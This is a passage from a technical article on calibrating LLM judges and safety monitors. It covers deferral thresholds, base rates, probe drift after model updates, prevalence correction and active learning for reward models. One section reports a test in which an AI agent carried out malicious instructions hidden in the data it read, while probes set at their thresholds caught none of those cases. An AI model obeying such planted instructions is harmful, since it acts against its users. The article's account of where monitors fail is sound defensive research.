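where $\bar{d}$ is the average and $s_d$ the standard deviation. On one set of 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points. That would have passed a test on the average alone, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule moved to 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing. In simulations, thresholds chosen by the average alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws. The stricter rule reduced this to about 5% with around 100 labels, and to under 1% when RewardBench and JudgeBench each had a threshold of their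 own. Jung and colleagues had found nearly the same failure rate for thresholds that just met their target.

Separate thresholds help because the same confidence can correspond to different error rates on different benchmarks. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of pairs in RewardBench and 5.7% in JudgeBench. Temperature scaling did not solve this. The best temperatures on a small labelled set were 0.65 for RewardBench, which raises confidence, and 2.15 for JudgeBench, which lowers it, and both made the probabilities worse on new cases.

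Label quality also matters, because a threshold fitted to faulty labels limits disagreement with those labels, which may not be the same as error. A team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts rechecked a sample of disputed cases. The sample included 26 cases from HaluEval, a benchmark of factual answers with supporting evidence, in which JEV and GPT-6 had both apparently been wrong. In 24 of them, the evidence contradicted the benchmark's label.

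JEV's confidence was least useful on misleading examples. In some RM-Bench pairs, the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style than the right one. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.76 on these pairs and 0.84 on pairs with matching styles. When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 17% of the misleading pairs and 5% of the matched ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 let the cascade match GPT-6 on the misleading pairs, but only by sending 76% of them to GPT-6. On prompts with strict formatting instructions, the AUROC was only 0.57.

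Even if we knew exactly which of the cheap judge's verdicts were wrong, deferring to a second judge would not fix the errors that both make. Of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 and repeated 15. The overlap can be much greater when the second judge is also cheap. Li and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. In the same study, a cascade that started with JEV saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

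Deferral failed on 200 general chatbot responses that the judges had to check for false statements without a reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Sending every case to a stronger model would hardly have helped, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels only 56% of the time and was even more confident.

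## Setting alarm thresholds for monitoring

A monitor scores everything a system produces and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. Monitoring differs from deferral mainly in how rare its targets are. JEV was wrong on 7% to 24% of the pairs in the cascade tests, but the outputs a monitor should catch, such as leaked personal data or working instructions for a weapon, might make up one in 10,000.

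At any threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad outputs that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that do. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a bad output. If $b$ is the share of all outputs that are bad, known as the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,\text{TPR}}{b\,\text{TPR} + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad outputs and raises false alarms on 1% of good ones. If 100 of a million outputs are bad, the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Precision is 0.9%, so reviewers must open about 112 alarms for each bad output they find. Catching every bad output would add only ten true alarms, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 47%. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) cites Axelsson's much earlier point about intrusion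 detection that, at realistic base rates, even a small false alarm rate overwhelms the analysts.

### Calibration when almost everything is harmless

In this example, a monitor that assigns every output a probability of 0 has an ECE of 0.0001, the gap between 0 and the true frequency of one in 10,000. Suppose the working monitor assigns 0.9 to everything it flags and 0 to everything else. Its ECE is 0.009, ninety times as high, although it flags 90 of the 100 bad outputs and the other monitor flags none. ECE averages over all outputs, and 99% of them are outputs that neither monitor would flag.

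Published calibration figures for guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, come from benchmarks with a very different mix of safe and unsafe examples. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 guard models on XSTest and six other benchmarks, and their average ECE ranges from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama Guard 4 has the median ECE, 12.7%, but its log loss (the cross-entropy loss from reward model training) is 1.69, by far the highest of the 13. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero, so Llama Guard 4 must have made some of its errors with extreme confidence. No practical threshold would catch a bad output scored near zero, and ECE doesn't show whether a model makes such errors.

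The ECE of a guard model also depends heavily on the test set. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another. When it classified responses, its ECE was 10% for one chatbot's responses and 49% for another's.

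### When the rate of bad outputs changes

Even a perfectly calibrated judge gives wrong probabilities when the base rate changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with score $s$ is bad are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{bad})}{P(s \mid \text{good})}$$

Suppose a developer calibrated the judge on equal numbers of good and bad outputs. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that an output is bad are 9 to 1, so a bad output is nine times as likely as a good one to get this score. If one output in 1,000 is bad in real use, the odds before scoring are 1 to 999, and a score of 0.9 raises them to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The score would have to reach 0.999 for the output to be as likely bad as good.

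The correction follows directly. With $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$,

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \text{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) - \text{logit}(b_{\text{old}})$$

This is another monotone rescaling, so the order stays the same.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models like JEV, recommends the same correction. It also cites Li and Yang's finding that 50 labelled examples from the new setting can restore most of the lost calibration. A random sample of that size is unlikely to help a monitor much, because if one output in 1,000 is bad, the sample has a 95% chance of containing no bad outputs.

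The correction assumes that only the rate of bad outputs has changed, and that good and bad outputs each get the same spread of scores as before. It fails when new kinds of bad output appear. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this on web requests, training detectors on six of seven families of attack and testing them on the seventh. When path traversal attacks (attempts to read files outside the permitted folder) were left out of training, ModernBERT, a small language model, gave 37% to 60% of them a probability of being an attack below 0.05, depending on the training run. At a threshold that allowed alarms on 5% of harmless requests, it caught between 50% and 81% of the path traversal attacks. It caught nearly all of them when its training had included path traversal. The base-rate correction would make matters worse, since at a rate of one attack in 1,000 requests it turns a probability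 of 0.05 into 0.00005.

With no added training on these attacks, JEV caught at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family at the same 5% threshold, and 82% to 97% at a 0.1% threshold. Its developer has not disclosed its training data, which may already include these public attacks. Changes in good outputs can also raise the false positive rate. JEV flagged 37% of requests that had the shape of a recent exploit but carried harmless values, so its false positive rate would rise sharply if such requests became common.

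Changes in the data usually damage probabilities more than rankings. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was correct and tested them on datasets they had not seen. The models' AUROC stayed high, but their lowest ECE was 0.206. How serious this is depends on whether a team has a fixed number of reviewers, can quantify the harm of misses and false alarms, or needs to report how often bad outputs occur.

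### Keeping the number of alarms fixed

A team that can review 1,000 alarms per million outputs should set its threshold so that 0.1% of outputs exceed it. Only the order of the scores then affects which outputs get reviewed, but the monitor must rank bad outputs at the very top. A high AUROC does not guarantee this. Suppose monitor C scores 90% of bad outputs above every good one and scatters the other 10% at random among the good ones. Monitor D scores every bad output above 95% of the good ones and below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, C catches just over 90% of bad outputs and D catches none.

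*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a similar gap in tests of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they monitor and so take very little compute to run. One monitor combined a probe with features of the text to recognise high-stakes requests, and had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 5%, it caught 64% of the high-stakes requests. The actual false positive rate was only 0.7%, so the monitor missed some of these requests because the threshold was stricter than necessary, not only because it ranked them poorly.

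A second test measured whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in the data it was reading, and the agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it raised no false alarms and caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent complied. The thresholds for three other monitors were too loose, producing 18.7% to 20% false alarms instead of the intended 10%. If the cases used to set the threshold had been like the test cases, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring.

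Gao counted false alarms per case because reviewers handle whole cases. If each harmless task has ten independent 5% chances of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. The false positive rate for single steps can therefore be much lower than the share of harmless tasks that people have to review.

Low thresholds on false alarms also take a lot of data to set. Even using the highest score in a sample of $m$ independent harmless cases as the threshold, a developer can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ only if

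$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 cases and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Gao had only 23 cases for an agent that used a web browser, so the procedure set no threshold.

These are minimum sizes for guaranteeing a limit, and hitting a target rate closely takes far more examples. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the approximate rule $n \approx 4/(r^2 p)$ for measuring a false positive rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$. Measuring 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless examples. Berlin also proposes rescaling scores so that each one corresponds to a fixed false positive rate. For example, 0.1% of harmless inputs score 0.5 or higher, and 0.01% score 0.7 or higher. The developer refits the scale for each new version of the detector, using only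 harmless examples, so teams that use the scores can keep their old thresholds. A score's meaning stays the same when the base rate changes, but it does not give the probability that an output is bad. On held-out card payments, a fraud detector's false positive rate was 0.1005% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.0093% at 0.7. The test covered only one detector and one data source, so it did not show how accurate the scale remains when harmless inputs change.

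Anthropic sets thresholds in a similar way for the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the team set thresholds for several versions so that each flagged or refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of conversations when it ran in the background on production traffic. An earlier system had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). That figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, few enough for chance to affect the result.

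Flag rates like these are close to the false positive rate when nearly all traffic is harmless, and a company can use them to estimate how many users or reviewers an alarm system will bother. Research papers on safety classifiers more often report average calibration. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates how likely a chatbot's unfinished response is to become unsafe, and *Safety Reconstructed* both report ECE and Brier scores. Anthropic could not use either measure to set a threshold that flags 0.1% of traffic.

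### Thresholds that drift

A threshold fixed in advance produces a stable number of alarms only while the scores of harmless outputs don't shift. Activation probes are especially prone to such shifts, because updating the model changes the activations they take as input.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. Across 16 updates to public models, the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

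The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. That would mean about 150,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts instead of 10,000, yet AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In the comparison where the false positive rate fell, the probe's detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A team that saw only the AUROC could not have detected either problem.

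A simple model explains most of the change in the false positive rate after an update. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false positive rate rises to 9.2%. AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts rise by the same amount. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

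After a model update, the alarm threshold can easily be reset by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and using the new scores. In nine comparisons that tested this with 1,000 prompts, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble current traffic. It also doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

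Product updates may cause less drift than the worst of these figures. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which tested the switch from a base model to its chat version. It changed that much in only three of the other nine, which mainly covered new releases of chat models and separate stages of their training. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference. No model had more than 9 billion parameters.

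### Weighing misses against false alarms

The $c/L$ rule for deferral also works for alarms, where $c$ is the loss from handling an alarm and $L$ is the loss from missing a bad output. The judge must be calibrated near the threshold, at the base rate of the monitored traffic. If $c/L = 0.05$ and one output in 1,000 is bad, a judge calibrated on balanced data should raise an alarm only at scores of 0.98 or higher. A score threshold of 0.05 would flag outputs whose probability of being bad is as low as about 0.005%.

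A developer can avoid probabilities by choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled data. When bad outputs are rare, the cost per output is approximately

$$b\,L\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-b)\,c\,\text{FPR}$$

Google DeepMind used a version of this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

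The weights can be interpreted only alongside a base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a weight of ten to one implies that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights imply a ratio of about 100. If attacks become ten times more common and a team keeps the same weights, it is in effect treating each missed attack as one-tenth as serious as before.

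The best threshold for one kind of prompt can also be a bad choice for another. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes in the table only on short prompts, then applied the same thresholds to prompts of up to a million tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, for comparison.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
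|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The four probes perform about equally well on short prompts. On long ones, the attention probe misses almost every attack because it averages over the whole text, which dilutes a short harmful passage. The MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so it can raise false alarms on very long harmless texts, which usually contain some tokens that score highly. The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging within short windows and taking the highest average. Its error rates still depend on the type of prompt. It raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

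### Estimating how often bad outputs occur

The share of outputs that a monitor flags is not the share that are bad, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the true and false positive rates are known, the flagged share $f$ satisfies $f = b\,\text{TPR} + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}$, and solving for the base rate gives

$$\hat{b} = \frac{f - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge flags 12% of outputs, with a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 0.90 and a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 0.95. The corrected estimate is $(0.12 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or about 8.2%. The correction works even though the judge's individual verdicts can be quite unreliable, as long as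 the error rates are accurate.

Those rates come from a labelled sample, so the estimate inherits its sampling error. With $n$ outputs scored by the judge, $m_0$ labelled good outputs and $m_1$ labelled bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\hat{b})^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{b}^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

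With labels for 200 good outputs and 200 bad ones, and a very large $n$, the 95% interval is 8.2% plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, because most outputs are good. Splitting the same 400 labels into 360 good outputs and 40 bad ones narrows the interval to plus or minus 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample, then using the results to decide how many more labels of each kind to collect.

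The correction becomes impractical for very rare events. The monitor in the opening example flags 1.0089% of outputs, and with exact error rates the formula recovers the true base rate of one in 10,000. If the team believes the false positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate rises to 12 in 10,000. If it believes 1.1%, the estimate is negative. By Berlin's rule, measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, the size of the base rate, would take about 4 million harmless examples. Checking all 10,089 alarms would take much less work. Reviewers would find the 90 real ones, and dividing by the true positive rate of 0.90 gives an estimate of 100 bad outputs.

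Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the labelled sample and the outputs being judged have different base rates, whereas several alternatives fail. This holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new kind of bad output lowers the judge's true positive rate from 0.90 to 0.60 while the real base rate stays at 8.2%. The judge now flags 9.5% of outputs, and the old correction gives an estimate of 5.3%. The incident rate appears to have fallen by a third because the judge is missing more bad outputs.

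Judges' errors can differ widely between ordinary business settings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people and two GPT models scored 242 customer service conversations using the same criteria. On two safety measures, the human scores were three to six times as high as the models' scores for telecom conversations, but only 1.1 to 1.8 times as high for retail ones. These are average scores from a small study, not error rates. Even so, a correction fitted to the retail conversations would have left most of the telecom gap in place.

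## Choosing which cases to have labelled

A team that trains a judge usually has far more cases than it can afford to label. Suppose it has a million pairs of responses and a budget for 5,000 labels. It could draw the pairs at random, or it could use the current judge's uncertainty to pick them, an approach called active learning. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, when they asked people about the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. The case for active learning rests on four premises:

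1. Some labels teach the judge more than others.
2. The labels that teach most belong to cases about which the judge is ignorant.
3. Current estimates of ignorance are good enough to find those cases.
4. A better judge is what the team wants.

Of the four premises, the hardest to dispute is that some labels teach a reward model more than others. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen answers to a prompt asking whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. A preference between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach a reward model almost nothing, but a preference between "positive" and "Neutral." would show which reading of the remark is right.

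### Rules for picking cases

The simplest rule picks the case on which the judge is least confident. For pairs of responses, this is the pair whose predicted preference is closest to one half. When a case has more than two possible labels, margin sampling similarly picks the case with the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely labels. Both rules use only the ordinary probabilities from a single model.

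BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) picks the case whose label is expected to give the most information about the judge. This is the case with the greatest ignorance $I(Y; \theta \mid x)$, as defined earlier. A common substitute for $I(Y; \theta \mid x)$ is the variance of the predicted probability across an ensemble.

Thompson sampling aims instead to find good responses while learning. It draws one plausible judge at random and picks the response that judge scores highest, so the chance of picking a response is about equal to the probability that it is the best. Double Thompson sampling draws two judges and asks people to compare the two judges' highest-scoring responses. If the ensemble's members disagree about whether a response is bad or terrible, BALD may request a label to find out, but Thompson sampling won't.

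Close pairs tend to score highly under BALD too. For a Bradley-Terry judge that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features, the information a label adds about the weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a method that queries near-ties because they are the most ambiguous, and gives a guarantee on how many labels the method needs. But the information also grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features. "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are nearly tied because they are nearly the same, so labelling that pair would add little information.

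### Two coins with the same odds

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to show what the least-confident rule misses. One is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The right prediction for the next flip of either coin is 50% heads, so the least-confident rule ranks them equally. But one flip of the trick coin reveals the result of every later flip, whereas a flip of the fair coin gives no information about later ones, so BALD scores the trick coin's flip at 1 bit and the fair coin's at 0.

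The difference can matter a lot. Suppose a player has 100 flips, chooses either coin for each one, and wins a dollar for every head. A player who flips only the fair coin wins \$50 on average. A player who flips the trick coin first, then stays with it after a head or switches to the fair coin after a tail, wins about \$75 on average. In the earlier examples, the necklace pair is like the fair coin and the drug-interaction pair is like the trick coin.

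Calibration can't tell the coins apart. Take 1,000 trick coins, half of them two-headed, and flip each one once. A forecaster who knows about the trick says 0.5 for every flip, and so does one who believes that all the coins are fair. Half the flips come up heads, so both have an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores and log losses are identical as well. The forecasters disagree only about several flips of the same coin:

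| Prediction for two flips of one coin | Both heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the trick | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Believes the coin is fair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every trick coin lands the same way on both flips. The informed forecaster gave the observed pair, whether two heads or two tails, a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit. The other forecaster gave it 0.25, for a loss of 2 bits. After ten flips, the losses are 1 bit and 10 bits.

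### Scoring predictions jointly

A joint prediction assigns a probability to each combination of labels for several cases. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, explain its connection to learning through the chain rule of probability:

$$-\log q(y_1, \dots, y_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term on the right is the loss on one case after the judge has updated on the earlier labels, so the joint loss measures how well a judge would learn from labels. The informed forecaster's loss is 1 bit on the first flip of a trick coin and zero afterwards, while the other forecaster's is 1 bit on every flip. For a judge that will never update, Kirsch and colleagues recommend the ordinary single-case loss.

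Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, prove that good joint predictions also limit the cost of bad decisions. Suppose a decision's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the outcomes of $\tau$ cases. Let $d_\tau$ be the expected KL divergence from the best joint prediction that the training data allow to the judge's own. Someone who picks the action that looks best under the judge's joint prediction then loses, on average, at most

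$$\sqrt{2\,d_\tau}$$

compared with someone who had the best prediction. A divergence of 0.02 caps the loss at 0.2. Good predictions for single cases offer no such protection when the payoff depends on several cases together. In one of their examples, a service recommends two films and wants the viewer to like at least one. Two of the films have a 62% chance each of appealing to an unknown viewer, and two others have 50% each. The films with the higher chances look better, but there is a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither. Each of the other two appeals to a different half of the audience, so recommending both succeeds almost every time.

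The same problem arises when a team sends cases to annotators in batches. Flipping one trick coin twice looks as if it should yield 2 bits, since each flip has a BALD value of 1, but the second flip only repeats the first. The correct value for a batch uses the joint entropy:

$$I(\theta;\, Y_1, \dots, Y_n) = H(Y_1, \dots, Y_n) - \sum_{i} H(Y_i \mid \theta)$$

This gives 1 bit for two flips of the same coin and 2 bits for flips of two different trick coins. A team that scores each pair separately could easily fill a batch with a hundred versions of the same question about drug interactions. To prevent this, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) combines a preference model's epistemic uncertainty with a measure of how varied the chosen prompts are. The method needed far fewer labels than random selection, and the variety term was crucial to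 avoiding redundant ones.

BALD can also choose strange prompts that users will never send, because it scores each case by how much its label would narrow down the judge's weights. A variant called expected predictive information gain instead scores each case by how much its label would reveal about the answers to a target set of cases. This better suits a team that knows what its users ask.

Osband and colleagues tested the joint predictions of common methods. They tuned each method carefully and used two-class problems generated from random neural networks, so they knew the true probabilities. Loss in the table is the KL divergence from those probabilities, and lower is better.

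| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, single cases | Loss, ten cases jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Someone choosing by ECE would pick the single network over the ensemble with prior functions, even though that ensemble is much better at joint prediction. An ordinary ensemble hardly improves on one network. Prior functions help by adding to each member a second network with fixed random weights. The trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one where there are data, but the fixed network's effect remains elsewhere, so the members disagree there. Langevin sampling, which draws many networks from an approximation of the set consistent with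 the data, did best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

They then used all the methods except Langevin sampling for Thompson sampling on problems with 1,000 possible actions. Over 50,000 steps, methods with a lower joint loss made clearly better choices, while the single-case loss did not correlate significantly with the quality of the choices. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so the experiment shows what calibration can miss but not how large the effect is for real judges. After first experiments on handwritten digits with dropout, Kirsch and colleagues doubted that current approximations make good joint predictions in large networks.

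### Does ignorance find the useful labels?

Lail tested the second premise in isolation, in a simulation of 2,000 items where the estimate of ignorance was correct by construction. When the items differed only in how many labels they already had, picking the top tenth by total uncertainty reduced error by 35% less than the best choice would have, while picking by ignorance did almost as well as the best choice. When every item had the same amount of evidence, the two rules did equally well.

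In a further simulation, Lail corrupted the judge's stated confidence, one of the signals the method uses to estimate ignorance. The ignorance rule beat the total-uncertainty rule by about 50 percentage points whether confidence was accurate, badly miscalibrated or exactly reversed, since the regression learned to correct for the reversal. The lead shrank to under 4 points when confidence carried no information but the judge's predictions still varied in quality. Adding a separate, middling-quality signal of how familiar each item was brought the lead back to 24 points. Active learning can thus tolerate poor calibration, but it needs a signal that varies with what the judge doesn't know. The sizes of these effects depend on how Lail built the simulation and don't carry over to real data.

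Methods that actually estimate what a reward model doesn't know have a mixed record at choosing which cases to have labelled. In 2022, Gleave and Irving tried this with ensembles of reward models and did no better than choosing at random. *RewardUQ* suggests that weak results like this may be because most earlier work built its reward models from general-purpose language models, when models already tuned for scoring would have worked better.

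The broadest recent comparison, in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), tested ordinary classifiers. It started with 1,000 labels, added 1,000 more in each of nine or ten rounds, and measured accuracy along the way. On two datasets of tabular records, no uncertainty method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most didn't even beat one with random selection. Within each method, picking by total uncertainty consistently worked better than picking by ignorance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ensembles beat the ordinary network with margin sampling. But most of that advantage came from being better classifiers, since ensembles given labels for randomly chosen examples already matched it.

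These results seem to contradict the coin example, where flipping the fair coin teaches us nothing even though the outcome is uncertain. Hofman and colleagues suggest that label noise is high near the boundary between two classes, and that labels there help to locate the boundary. But a correct calculation of expected information would already include that benefit, so they acknowledge that the results may reflect poor estimates of ignorance more than a flaw in the idea. Any rule that scores cases separately is also likely to choose redundant ones when 1,000 labels are bought at a time.

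For reward models, the most favourable evidence comes from small networks. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, start from the observation that a network with thousands of weights may need to vary in only a few directions to fit the data. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the reward model briefly on a small starting set and record how its weights move.
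2. Find the 200 directions that account for most of the movement.
3. Keep a normal distribution over positions in those directions, and update it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects.
4. Draw 100 reward models from that distribution, and use them to find the comparison with the greatest expected information.

The method was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, navigating a maze and twirling a pen, with 60 labelled comparisons per task. In most tasks it learned more from each label than four established methods did, including ensembles and dropout, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. Active selection matched or beat random selection for all five methods when the selection rule was expected information, but at least one method did worse than random when the rule was disagreement or total entropy. The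 new method had the lowest ECE in a test on one of the tasks, though the experiment can't show that calibration caused the better selection. No one has shown that tracking so few directions is enough for a reward model with billions of weights.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) had already reported that double Thompson sampling reached a high level of performance with far fewer queries than random selection, and that it also beat the best rule that used a reward model without uncertainty estimates. The feedback was used to train only the reward model, and the language model that wrote the responses stayed fixed.

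### A better judge or a better policy

Most teams train a reward model in order to train a policy, and a label that improves the reward model may not improve the policy. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models from all five methods, and the policies performed about equally, even though some of the reward models fitted the preferences better.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt in a public collection, 30 language models each wrote a response. A small ensemble on top of a frozen language model estimated every response's score and uncertainty, a selection rule chose two responses, and an LLM judge labelled the better one. The researchers collected one dataset per selection rule. On each dataset, they trained a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and a policy. They trained the policy with DPO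 (direct preference optimization), which adjusts a policy to favour the winner of each labelled pair without using a separate reward model.

Suppose the estimated gap between two responses is $\Delta$, and the gap could plausibly be 2 points larger or smaller. If $\Delta = 0$, the plausible preference probabilities run from 0.12 to 0.88, a width of 0.76. If $\Delta = 3$, they run from 0.73 to 0.99, a width of 0.26. A rule called InfoMax, which is designed only to gain information, picks the pair with the widest range, so it would pick the one with $\Delta = 0$. DeltaUCB, one of two rules that the paper proposes, picks the pair with the highest upper end, which is the one with $\Delta = 3$. The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws two plausible judges and pairs the response that one scores highest with the response that the other scores lowest.

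The table shows gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four policy benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that differences of 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models are large enough to be meaningful.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
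| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best against worst of all 30, as scored by the LLM judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Pure information-seeking produced a slightly better reward model than random selection, though the difference was just under the margin that counts as meaningful, and a clearly worse policy. Always pairing a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, and assuming the large model's response was better, produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A team that judged the datasets by their reward models would therefore have ranked the most useful one for DPO last.

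DPO explains much of this, because it trains the policy directly on the pairs that annotators label. When two answers are equally good, the label can be very informative about the annotator's preferences but do little to improve the policy. Double Thompson sampling had this problem because it found good responses but then compared them with each other. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the rules that seek large gaps beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

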